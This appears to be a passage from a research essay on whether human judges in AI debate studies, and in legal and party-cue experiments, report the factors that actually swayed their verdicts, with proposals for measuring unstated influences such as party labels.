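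This is an unmentioned influence, meaning a factor that changes verdicts but doesn't appear in the stated reasons. The estimate is imprecise. Doubling the interval for the average shift gives a range of about 6 to 28 judges in 100, and at the low end the 17 mentions could account for every judge the devices swayed. The estimate also assumes that the devices swayed judges who wrote explanations as much as they swayed the others.

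One judge of the necklace debate read a version in which the colonel's accuser, on Side B, argued at extra length. The judge voted for Side B and wrote, "Side B presents a more persuasive argument because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit". The coders counted this as mentioning a flaw in reasoning, which is generous, since the judge is praising the argument. The judge may have accurately reported what they found persuasive, but we can't tell from the explanation whether a shorter speech about the same suit would have worked as well.

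The longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, so some of the unmentioned influence may have come from substance. A judge persuaded by that reason could give a correct and complete explanation that still omits what the researchers changed.

Asking judges directly didn't reveal much more. After the verdict, 55% of the judges of manipulated debates reported noticing at least some biased debating, but so did 49% of the judges who had read a plain debate. Of the judges who correctly named the side with the device, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the bias may have led these judges to discount the argument. But the judges named the side after voting, and people may find it easier to see bias in a debater they have just rejected.

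Liu and colleagues don't report the judges' ratings of how much bias had affected their own decisions. But they have released the judges' anonymized responses, so other researchers may still be able to compare those ratings with the measured effect of the devices.

### What other debate studies asked judges

No AI debate study appears to have coded whether judges' reasons involved political identity. The detective-story codebook has no category for it. The closest category covers reasons based on the judge's own circumstances, and only two judges had a main reason of that kind. Three other debate studies collected some of the material needed for such coding.

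Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges the most questions. Their debaters, mostly people and many from a university debate team, argued over the answer to a question about a science fiction story that the judge couldn't read. Afterward, the researchers had each judge explain on a form why they had got the answer right or wrong, rate how sound their reasoning had been, and name any other factors important to their decision.

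But the judges had already seen the correct answer when they filled in the form. A judge who has just learned that they were wrong will look for a mistake, which a judge who was right has little reason to do. Such explanations may help judges improve, which was one of the researchers' aims, but they are poor evidence of what a judge was thinking when they reached the verdict. A political question would have no answer to reveal, so this particular distortion wouldn't arise.

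The researchers also sorted the wrong verdicts by the errors that led to them. The category "Judge bias/pathos," for judges persuaded by rhetoric and style, applied to 8% of these verdicts, or about two debates. A more common category, at 29%, was a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's false intuition. These codes are the researchers' diagnoses of what went wrong, not reasons the judges stated. They also cover only wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often rhetoric swayed judges who reached the right verdict. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who start out with strong views.

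Carro and colleagues measured what their 507 judges believed beforehand and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The results concern the answers and ratings, not coded reasons. The little-known topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, make it easier to see whether debate corrects a false belief, but such a belief is probably a poor indicator of a judge's political camp.

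Of the judges in two of that study's conditions, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. In the detective-story study, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. So a judge's confidence is not generally a reliable sign that the verdict had a good basis.

Some participants in the study by Carro and colleagues also discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, and others exchanged short messages with two language models. People in such discussions tend to say why they hold a view, so the records could be worth coding. Coders would need to be careful, though, because a judge trying to persuade a group will choose reasons the group might accept.

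Rahman and colleagues came closest to studying political reasons. They classed judges as skeptics if they thought the COVID-19 virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work, and recorded whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, from 62% to 69% for skeptics and from 64% to 71% for judges with mainstream views. The researchers included political stance in their analysis of sessions in which a single AI advisor argued for one answer. Their analysis of the debates instead included the type of place where the judge lived, so it doesn't show whether conservatives and liberals judged differently.

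Rahman and colleagues print some of the judges' written justifications as samples, but they report coding only the AI debaters' persuasion strategies. The samples suggest that it would be worth coding both the justifications and the judges' earlier comments. In one session, an AI advisor wrongly told a skeptic that air conditioning hadn't been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. The skeptic replied that this was good to hear and that the spread of COVID had been overrated. In the final justification, the judge wrote only that they agreed with the AI, because otherwise the spread would have been worse.

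A coder who used the rent control codebook and saw only that justification would mark source and evidence. The earlier comment shows that the judge also welcomed the conclusion. It doesn't show that the judge welcomed it out of loyalty to other skeptics, or that a less welcome conclusion would have failed to persuade, but a researcher could test both possibilities.

Even the full set of justifications would be small for this purpose. The debates produced 448 usable sessions from 51 judges, whom the researchers had selected partly because they explained their reasoning well. If 5% of the justifications mentioned a party or another group, that would be about 22 mentions, several of which might come from the same judge. That would be enough to improve a codebook, but not to compare conservatives with liberals. The mentions also couldn't be checked against a measured party effect, because no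 debate in the study varied which party supported a claim.

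## Party labels and the reasons people give for their views

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, ran the kind of test that these debate studies lack, varying which party supported a welfare policy and asking students what had influenced their views. Across four studies, the students mostly followed their party but attributed their views to the policy's merits. In the last study, coders examined what the students wrote and found that party had influenced their reasons as well as their conclusions.

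### One welfare policy, two sponsors

In Study 1, Cohen recruited college students who were committed liberals or conservatives and felt strongly about welfare. He told them the study was about memory for current events and gave them an invented newspaper report on a state welfare proposal.

Some students read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, job training and college tuition. Others read about a strict one that paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. No existing American program was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. The report also gave the proposal's support in the House as 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each party. The table shows the average support of 72 students on a scale from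 1 to 7.

| Policy and sponsor | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Across the two policies, liberals' support averaged 5.46 when Democrats were in favor and 3.15 when they weren't. Conservatives' support averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. The party effect was therefore 2.3 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives.

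The students then rated, also from 1 to 7, how much four factors had contributed to their attitude. They gave 5.88 to their own philosophy of government and 5.71 to the details of the proposal. Their experience with people on welfare got 3.33, and "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" came last with 3.25.

The table doesn't quite support Cohen's conclusion that the policy's content had no persuasive effect once students knew which party supported it. Both liberals and conservatives preferred the generous policy to the stringent one when Republicans were in favor, and leaned the other way, though less clearly, when Democrats were. These differences mostly cancel out in the averages, but they suggest that students had noticed the details and cared about them. A student who said the details shaped their view may have been right, while still badly underestimating the party's influence.

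### Support with and without a label

Everyone in Study 1 learned where the parties stood, so it couldn't show what students would have thought without that information. Studies 2 and 3 added groups who read about the policies with no mention of a party. The 54 liberals in Study 2 each read about one policy, while the 31 conservatives in Study 3 saw both policies side by side.

| Group | Support for the generous policy | Support for the stringent policy |
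|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, Democrats back the stringent policy | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, Republicans back the generous policy | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Without party labels, both liberals and conservatives preferred the policy that fitted their ideology. Adding the labels reversed both preferences. Liberals who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as other liberals did.

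Cohen says the liberals who saw labels gave no weight to the policy's content, but Study 2 can't establish that. In the labeled groups, party and content always pulled in opposite directions. If liberals still gave the generous policy the 1.44-point advantage it had without labels, a party effect of 3.24 points would produce exactly the reversal in the table. Party mattered more than content, but content may still have mattered a good deal.

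Another problem was that students might have followed the quoted politicians' arguments rather than the party. Cohen therefore gave 29 more liberals the generous policy with no quotations, and told some of them only what percentage of each party supported it. Average support was 5.20 with no party named and 4.07 when Democrats opposed the policy. These students sealed their unsigned questionnaires in envelopes, so they had little reason to hide their party's influence from the experimenter, but they still rated that influence as low.

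The labels also didn't seem to make the students read less carefully. In Study 3, students who saw labels recalled an average of 9.8 policy details, compared with 10.1 for those who didn't, and reported reading just as carefully. A debate judge who can recall both sides' arguments may therefore still have decided by party.

### How the label changed the facts

Study 4 looked at what students thought they were supporting or opposing. Forty-nine liberals read an invented magazine article about a federal program that would guarantee job training and work to poor people on welfare. One group also read that Democrats opposed the program and Republicans supported it.

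The students spent four minutes listing their thoughts. They also wrote an editorial for or against the program, believing a campus institute would use it to inform public policy. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read counted the favorable and unfavorable descriptions of the program. "Provides effective job training" counted as describing a generous program, and "provides only menial labor" a stringent one. The coders also rated how much each editorial stressed personal responsibility relative to helping people in need.

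| Measure | No party named | Democrats opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the program, 1 to 7 | 4.97 | 3.67 |
| Editorials in favor | 76% | 29% |
| Generous minus stringent qualities, in listed thoughts | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Editorials that on balance described a stringent program | 16% | 54% |
| Stress on personal responsibility over aid, 1 to 5 | 2.68 | 2.09 |

Students who saw no label tended to describe a program that would help poor people find work and support themselves. Many who knew that Democrats opposed it wrote about menial jobs. They also put more weight on direct help for the poor, so requiring people to work looked like a retreat from helping them. The label also affected which facts students mentioned. Both groups disliked the mandatory participation rule, but those who saw the label mentioned it more often.

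Cohen argues that the label mainly changed what students believed they were judging. When his statistical model accounted for how liberal the program seemed to them, whether their thoughts were positive or negative, and which values they stressed, the label had no remaining effect on support. But this result doesn't establish whether those perceptions and thoughts shaped students' support or followed from it. The editorial came at the end of the session, and a student who had already turned against the program would need something to say against it, so the talk of menial labor could have been a result of the opposition rather than its cause.

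Another result fits Cohen's account less well. Some students read an article with vague arguments for the program, and others read one with scientific evidence that it worked. The label made the vague arguments seem weak, but students found the scientific evidence equally strong with or without the label. If the label worked by helping students fill in what the article left unclear, it should have had less effect on support among those who read the evidence. Cohen found no such difference, but only about a dozen students read each version, so he could easily have missed one.

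A change in perceived facts doesn't have to come from loyalty either. A liberal student who knows only what one article says might reasonably infer from the Democrats' opposition that the program has a catch, and guess that the jobs are bad. The judge who trusts the Civic Party on housing presents the same problem, except that the student reports the guess about the jobs and leaves out the party that prompted it.

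### Coding a reason that the party shaped

Suppose Tom reads that the Civic Party opposes the rent cap, and he pictures the affected landlords as retired couples who would have to sell. If the party had supported the cap, he would have pictured large companies that could easily absorb the loss. When he writes that landlords will sell, he is sincere, and that belief may have directly settled his vote, even though the party's position shaped the belief.

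A coder using the rent-control codebook would label this reason "evidence", and would give the same label to a judge's statement that landlords could afford the cap. Suppose 60 of 100 judges cite evidence when the party opposes the cap, and 45 of those 60 say that landlords will sell. When the party supports the cap, 60 of 100 again cite evidence, but 45 of them say that landlords can afford it. A researcher who looked only at the count for "evidence" would miss a large change in what judges believed about housing.

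Coders should therefore also record which claim the judge makes and which side it helps. For reasons coded as values, they should note which value the judge cites. Cohen's coders could detect the label's influence because they separated descriptions of good jobs from descriptions of bad ones. With this detail recorded, a researcher who has randomly assigned the party's position could compare the two groups and detect the label's influence even if no judge mentions a party.

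The comparison still has a weakness because if the party's position changes verdicts, it will change reasons too, since people who vote against a cap tend to give reasons against it. To find out whether the label changes beliefs before judges decide, a researcher could ask them after reading but before voting to estimate how many landlords would sell. Some judges will have privately decided by then, so their answers wouldn't fully establish whether the belief or the verdict came first. The question might also change how they vote, so a random half of the judges should vote without answering it.

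### Whether the students denied the influence

Cohen writes that his participants denied the influence of their party, but the wording of his questions makes this less certain. He asked about "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes", which is an odd way to describe an endorsement by members of Congress. The phrase seems to refer to ordinary voters, covers both parties at once, and uses the word "typical", which Cohen later dropped because it was pejorative. A student could truthfully say that the typical Republican had little effect on her and still admit that Republican leaders' positions mattered to her.

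The questions in Study 2 were about "other Democrats and Republicans" instead, and those in Study 3 were about what Democratic versus Republican lawmakers "apparently believe." These were closer, but none was about how much it had mattered to students that their own party supported or opposed the policy, or whether they would have answered differently if the parties had switched sides.

Participants did acknowledge some party influence. On a scale where 1 meant that a factor didn't contribute at all, their average ratings for party influence in the four studies ranged from 3.11 to 3.43. Even students who had read nothing about the parties' positions rated it about 3 on average, presumably because they were thinking of their party's general outlook.

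A better check is whether the rating rises when the article names a party. Cohen made this comparison in Studies 2, 3 and 4 and in the follow-up with sealed envelopes. The rating was higher with the label every time, by 0.51 to 0.56 points. None of the four differences was statistically significant, which Cohen took as a sign that students were unaware of the influence. But we would also expect a rise of about half a point in all four small studies if students were partly aware of it. For two of the comparisons, Cohen says only that the test statistic was below 1, so pooling the four results takes some guesswork. A rough calculation gives an average rise of about 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.

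It is also unclear how much the rating of party influence should have risen. In Study 4, naming the party lowered support by 1.3 points and raised that rating by 0.5, but one scale measures support and the other measures contribution, so a point on one doesn't correspond to any particular number of points on the other.

Students' ratings of other people are better evidence that they underestimated their party's influence. In Study 4 they rated lawmakers' influence on their own view at 3.43, on the average Democrat at their school at 5.24, and on the average Republican there at 5.61. They rated the same factor each time, so its wording can't easily explain the gap. These students were more committed than the average Democrat and might have differed from their classmates, but Cohen's measurements give little reason to think they were unusually independent.

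They also gave the details of the program more credit when the label was present, rating them 6.00 on average, compared with 5.19 without it. Perhaps they had examined the details more closely to work out why Democrats were opposed. A researcher who relied on these ratings would have concluded that substance mattered most in the group that the party had swayed.

Asking judges about each other's partisanship wouldn't be a safe substitute. The students thought that party lawmakers influenced Republicans more than Democrats, but *Conservatives' more rigid thinking styles...* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which the two groups shifted toward their party's position about equally across dozens of issues. Judges' guesses about their political opponents may reflect their opinion of those opponents more than how anyone voted.

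A more precise question for the rent-control debate would be, "If the Civic Party had supported the cap and the arguments had been the same, how would you have voted?" The researcher could compare the share of judges who say they would have switched with the measured party effect, since both are percentages of judges. Tom would probably still say that he'd have voted the same way. But his answer would be about the influence that the experiment measures, so if he were wrong, the question's wording wouldn't be the cause.

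### When policy details count for more

In other experiments, policy content mattered more than it seemed to in Cohen's. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments that compared the effects of policy information and party cues, which signal where a party stands. When people had some information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did. Bullock also found, as Cohen had, that party cues didn't stop people from thinking about the policy. He adds that people rarely have even a little of this information, so party cues may matter more in everyday politics than in his experiments.

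Cohen's students also had policy details, so information alone doesn't explain the disagreement. His samples were small, and he had picked the students for their strong political commitments. He didn't claim that party always outweighs content, and suggested that liberals might well reject a Democratic proposal to abolish all welfare. How much party matters relative to content depends partly on how far apart the policies are and how prominently the article displays the label, and researchers choose these differently.

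Tappin and McKay (2026) ran two large experiments on American adults, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*. They varied how much people learned about a policy and, separately, how much effort they put into thinking. Policy information reduced the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself did not. The strength of the effect varied by issue, according to the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the work, *Policy over party* (2026).

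If this carries over to AI debates, telling judges to think harder won't make them much less partisan, while giving them more facts might. A debate provides plenty of information, but the debaters contradict each other, and a judge who can't tell whose figures are right may use party labels to decide which to believe.

Information can also reduce the effect of a label without making people less loyal. The foundation's summary mentions that some people may search policy details for new signs of which position fits their social group. A judge could learn from a debate that the rent cap would mainly help students in city apartments, decide that it was the other side's kind of policy, and vote against it. The party label would not have affected that vote, and the judge could truthfully cite a fact from the debate as the reason.

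People also seem to resist their party more when they already have a view. Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026), in *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, reanalyzed 243 studies in which 434,079 people chose between hypothetical candidates. In the American studies, partisans typically preferred a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views to one from their own party who didn't. This is good evidence that party doesn't override everything. But these experiments take people's policy views as given, and those views may have come from a party.

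Party cues can strongly affect people's views on less familiar questions. In an experiment described on a University at Buffalo blog in 2026, Democrats and Republicans were more likely to support policies their own party endorsed. In some of the less visible policy areas, the endorsement changed which side most of a party's supporters took. Ruth, who has long believed that owners should set their own prices, might therefore ignore her party on the rent cap but follow it on a technical question about zoning. A researcher who measured the party effect only on rent control would know little about how she judges the zoning debate, even if she cited the same principle in both.

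## Legal judges' written reasons and what moved their rulings

Legal judges ought to know better than Cohen's students what decided a case, because they explain rulings for a living. Their training also makes clear what should count, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately in that situation. Researchers have tested judges' accuracy by varying something the law tells them to ignore and then comparing the rulings with the written reasons.

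### One appeal, two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting the crimes of an armed group in Bosnia. He had supplied the group with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was attacking civilians. Both sides agreed that he hadn't aimed his help specifically at the crimes, so the judges had to decide whether the law required that for a conviction.

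The researchers randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants, who differed in ways irrelevant to the legal question. Ante Horvat was a Croat who had expressed deep regret about the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and told it he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

They also randomly assigned an earlier decision by the same court. In one version, that decision had included specific aim in its definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the defendant. In the other, it had rejected the requirement. Both precedents were weak, and the lawyers' briefs gave judges respectable grounds for following or dismissing either one. The study's *Online Appendix* lists every vote, which gives these totals for convictions upheld:

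| Defendant | Precedent helps him | Precedent hurts him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The rates differ by 45 percentage points between the defendants, a gap Spamann and Klöhn found statistically significant (p < .01). They differ by 3 points between the precedents, in the opposite direction from what would be expected under the law.

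The judges' explanations give the opposite impression. Three judges gave no reasons, one of them because time had run out. Twenty of the other 29 discussed the precedent, and ten of those followed it. Most of the rest wrote about what the general had known or the text of the statute. Nobody cited his nationality or his insults to the tribunal. The closest anyone came was a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

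Spamann surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Their predictions agreed with the judges' reasons, but the votes supported neither the predictions nor the reasons. In the job-application experiment, the observers' guesses similarly agreed with the readers' reports.

The two defendants differed in nationality, career and attitude, so the gap may have little to do with nationality. A judge repelled by a general who gloats about the dead isn't necessarily favoring one group over another. The study is good evidence that something the judges didn't mention influenced their rulings, but that influence wasn't necessarily the defendant's group identity.

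### Later experiments with legal judges

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant traits, and could rule out that it was much larger. This supports the ranking from the American study but not the figure of 45 points, because the traits could have a larger effect than precedent and still have a modest one.

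In *Law Matters*, another preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges spend 50 minutes on a car-accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The results may differ because people in a car accident arouse weaker feelings than Vuković does. The 45-point gap may also be partly luck, because small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects.

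The result also depends on who is judging. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the same appeal. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant and not with the precedent, while the students' did the opposite. The two groups also differed in their written reasons and in which documents they opened, which the software recorded. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it behaved like the students.

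Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we are likely to learn how courts decide only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges. A debate researcher should likewise test the people whose verdicts will train the model, because a finding that law students' reasons match their votes wouldn't show that the same is true of those people.

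### What silence proves

If an experiment has measured a factor's effect, reasons that never mention the factor can help show how many people it influenced without their saying so.

Let D be the party effect in the rent-control debate when researchers randomly assign the Civic Party's position. Some judges, a share s, would vote against the cap only if the party opposed it. A few others, a share r, might vote against it only if the party supported it. Everyone else votes the same way in both versions, so D = s − r, and s must be at least as large as D.

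Because the assignment is random, s should be about the same among the judges who read that the party opposes the cap. Let m be the share of those judges who cite the party's position. Even if the party swayed every one of them, they account for at most m of the judges it swayed. Therefore

share swayed without saying so ≥ D − m.

In the earlier example, D is 20 points. If 6% of the judges who read that the party opposes the cap mention its position, then at least 14 in 100 followed the party without saying so. If 25% mention it, the formula gives a negative number, so we can't tell whether any judges followed the party without saying so. The party's position may have swayed only judges who mentioned it, or it may have swayed different judges.

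The researcher can improve the estimate by counting only mentions from judges who voted the way the party was pushing. If someone writes "my party is against the cap, but I'm for it", the party did not turn that person against it. But if coders or a phrase search miss some mentions, m is too low and the calculation overstates the silence. Judges who leave the box blank also count as silent.

In the 2016 study, D is 45 points. None of the judges in Vuković's case cited his traits, so m is zero. The calculation therefore implies that at least 45 in 100 judges would have ruled differently on Horvat and didn't say so. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse but ruled against him, so that mention doesn't change the result for Horvat's case.

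With only 32 judges, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 67 points. The appendix marks three votes as apparent mistakes, because the judges recorded a reversal but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction. Correcting those votes shrinks the gap to 40 points. Also leaving out the three judges who gave no reasons shrinks it to 33 points, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual level (p ≈ 0.08).

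The value of m is also uncertain. None of the 14 judges who gave reasons in Vuković's case mentioned his traits, but even if 10% of federal judges would mention them, a sample of 14 would include no such judge about 23% of the time. If D were 12 points and m were 10%, we could conclude only that at least 2 judges in 100 were silently swayed. That combination is unlikely, but the study is much stronger evidence that some judges were silently swayed than that nearly half were.

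If judges don't mention sympathy in their written reasons for the car-accident rulings, this shows that the reasons are incomplete only if sympathy had a measured effect on the rulings. If sympathy played no part, the judges left out nothing that mattered.

### Unaware or unwilling to say

The calculation does not distinguish between a judge who never noticed the influence and one who noticed it but didn't mention it. Such an omission is not necessarily dishonest, because a written judgment is a public justification, meant to show the losing side and any higher court why the ruling is lawful. A judge who knows that a defendant disgusts her may leave this out because disgust is not a legal ground.

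The federal judges in the experiment had less reason to hide anything, because Spamann promised in the invitation not to record their names and to destroy handwritten answers after transcribing them. But Spamann also asked them to "sketch the reasons for your judgment," which an experienced judge would probably take as a request for legal grounds.

Chinese courts are a clearer case of a reason that judges have a motive to omit. The Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, except for a small set of official Guiding Cases. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges. Besides the two weak precedents, they used a strong one, the real court's acquittal in the original case with the names and some facts changed. Judges upheld the conviction in 4 of 10 cases with the strong precedent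 and in 32 of 38 with a weak one, a difference of 44 percentage points.

Only 14 of the 48 judges (29%) mentioned the precedent in their reasons. If the same share of the ten judges with the strong precedent mentioned it, at least 15% followed it without saying so. The precedent's effect was also about the same when the researchers excluded the judges who mentioned it. This check is suggestive but not decisive, because the precedent a judge received may have affected whether they mentioned it.

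The judges are unlikely to have overlooked the precedent. Computer logs show that they spent an average of 2.9 minutes on it and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. They must have known they had read it, and they had a professional reason not to say so. But they may not have known that it changed their ruling. The evidence that precedent had a large effect is also thin. It comes from ten judges, and the seven-country study could barely detect any effect.

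American judges, who saw only the weak precedents, often discussed them, even though the precedents had no detectable effect on their rulings. Chinese judges mostly didn't mention precedents, including one that seems to have had a large effect. Both groups' written reasons roughly matched what their legal systems expect of judges.

Researchers could look for deliberate omission by varying who will read the reasons. They could tell a random half of the judges that the debaters' developers will publish their justifications, and tell the other half that only the researchers will see them and that loyalty to a party is an acceptable answer. If more judges mention the party in the private group, some judges in the public group left it out deliberately. If both groups mention it equally often, judges may be unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it to anyone. Cohen's students rated their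 party's influence low even when they sealed their answers in unsigned envelopes.

Asking judges better questions may uncover a reason they are hiding, but it won't uncover an influence they haven't noticed.

### Reasons that switch sides

American trial lawyers can remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. Since the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Batson v. Kentucky*, they can't do so because of race, and a lawyer accused of this must give a race-neutral explanation. *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) tested how much such explanations reveal. Participants chose between two prospective jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other skeptical about statistics. The researchers varied which of them was Black.

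Race affected the choices, but participants rarely mentioned it. According to the law journal article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, 96% gave either a juror's familiarity with police misconduct or a juror's skepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they don't know about the *Batson* rule. The 96% figure can't be used as m, however, because someone whose main reason was skepticism about statistics might have mentioned race as a lesser one.

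A lawyer could sensibly worry about either trait, so each explanation is reasonable on its own. The bias shows only when researchers compare explanations and find that participants tend to cite whichever trait the Black juror has.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, studied this kind of switch in six experiments on hiring and college admissions. People exaggerated the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022), written for employers, gives the example of a man competing with women for a job. People tend to choose him and cite his experience if he has more experience but less education, and to choose him and cite his education if the reverse is true. Norton and colleagues say that this lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. The man has the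 qualification they cite, so they have no obvious reason to doubt their own explanation.

Some arithmetic shows how a switch can reveal the influence of gender when nobody mentions it. Suppose a man and a woman are the only candidates, one with more experience and the other with more education. Let a be the share of people who choose the man when he has the experience, and b the share who choose him when he has the education. The experienced candidate then wins a of the choices when that candidate is the man, and 1 − b when it is the woman. The effect of gender is the difference:

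a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1.

If people cared only about qualifications, a and b would add up to 100% and the effect of gender would be zero. If both are 70%, the effect is 40 points. If everyone also cites the chosen candidate's advantage, 70% will cite experience in one version and 30% in the other. The full effect of gender then appears in the codes for experience and education, even though no one mentions gender.

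The same design would work for the rent cap. One debater could argue against the cap entirely from sales figures, and the other could argue for it from tenants' right to security, while the researcher randomly varied which side the Civic Party took. If party members say that evidence should decide the question when their party opposes the cap, and that values should decide it when their party supports the cap, the codes for their reasons will change with the party's position, even though every reason would still be substantive.

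This kind of switch mostly repeats what the votes already show, since people usually cite the strong point of the side they chose. But it also shows that some judges don't apply the standard they state. If Tom put evidence first, he would vote against his party whenever the other side had the better figures. With enough debates per judge, a researcher could check this for Tom individually. Judges can reasonably use different standards for different topics, but their standards shouldn't keep changing with a party label that the researcher assigns at random.

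In Vuković's case, all five federal judges who discussed the precedent that hurt him followed it. In Horvat's case, three of the six who discussed the same precedent followed it, and the other three found grounds not to. With eleven judges, chance could easily produce that difference.

Asking people to choose their standard in advance may prevent them from changing it to suit the person they favor. In the three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants redefined a job's requirements to match the credentials of applicants of the gender they favored. Discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

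Debate judges could similarly say what would settle the question before they learn where any party stands. A broad commitment such as "evidence matters most" would still let a judge favor one side by deciding afterwards whose evidence was better. A more specific commitment, such as how many landlords would have to sell before a rent cap did more harm than good, would be harder to reinterpret.

### Whether writing reasons changes the ruling

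Asking people for their reasons can itself change their decisions, as some studies of people who explained their thinking while they worked also found. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this on serving Chinese judges, using material designed to make them feel negatively about a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away.

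The benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the writing, because a forced period of deliberation had a similar effect in Liu's second experiment. In the third, judges left the writing of reasons to someone else, as many legal judges do with their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. Having an AI model draft the justification for a judge to approve on a debate platform would be a similar arrangement.

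Expecting to explain a ruling may affect it less than working through the explanation before choosing a side. The federal judges in the war-crimes study knew from the start that they would have to summarize their reasons, yet the two defendants still fared very differently.

Debate researchers usually ask judges for their reasons after the verdict, when asking can't change the verdict but the judge already has a decision to defend. Asking beforehand might produce fairer verdicts, but a developer who wants that benefit would have to ask every judge, as with explanations given while reading. Liu's results concern the rulings, so they don't show that reasons written beforehand are more accurate.

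Writing reasons might affect more than a judge's bias. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that people expect written reasons to make legal judges follow legal rules more closely, but that earlier experiments hadn't tested this when the rule conflicts with what seems fair in a particular case. They designed four experiments around such conflicts, comparing decisions made with and without reasons. A similar conflict could arise in a debate. If Ruth has to defend her vote in writing, she might give more weight to an unanswered point, which is easy to defend in a sentence, and less to her principle about property. Her verdict would then change even though neither consideration concerns her party.

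Written judgments may also contain signs of bias that judges don't state as a reason. *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender* (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 29,571 cases from Kenya, where courts assign judges to cases at random. Defendants were about 4 percentage points more likely to win if they shared the judge's gender and 5 points if they shared the judge's ethnicity. Plaintiffs gained no clear advantage. Rulings that such favoritism might explain tended to have shorter written judgments, and when the possible favoritism was ethnic, later judgments also cited the rulings less often. The researchers suggest that biased rulings may be of lower quality.

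A judgment's short length is still weak evidence that it was biased. If defendants won half their cases before judges of their own ethnicity, an effect of 5 percentage points would account for only about 5 of every 50 wins. Most of those defendants would also have won before another judge. Some judgments are also short because the case was simple.

The Kenyan researchers learned more from how judges wrote in general. They used software to measure how strongly a judge's wording linked women with family rather than careers, or with negative rather than positive words. A judge one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2 points less likely to rule for a female defendant. A debate researcher with many justifications from each judge could look for a similar pattern in how judges describe the two parties' supporters, including in debates where the judges never cite party as a reason.

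## Comparing stated weights with weights inferred from choices

A judge who explains a verdict in their own words can leave out the party without deciding to. In structured elicitation, the researcher lists the party as a factor, so the judge has to give it a weight, even if that weight is zero. If the judge has voted on enough debates, the researcher can also estimate from the votes how much the party mattered and compare that estimate with the stated weight, which isn't possible with a free-form explanation.

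### Four ways to ask

| Question to the judge | What it makes easy to hide |
|---|---|
| "How much did each factor matter, from 1 to 7?" | Trade-offs, because every factor can get a 6 |
| "Divide 100 points among the factors." | A large influence, behind a small figure that looks candid |
| "Rank the factors." | Distances, because second place can mean a near tie or almost nothing |
| "Would you have voted differently if your party had taken the other side?" | Any influence too weak to change this particular vote |

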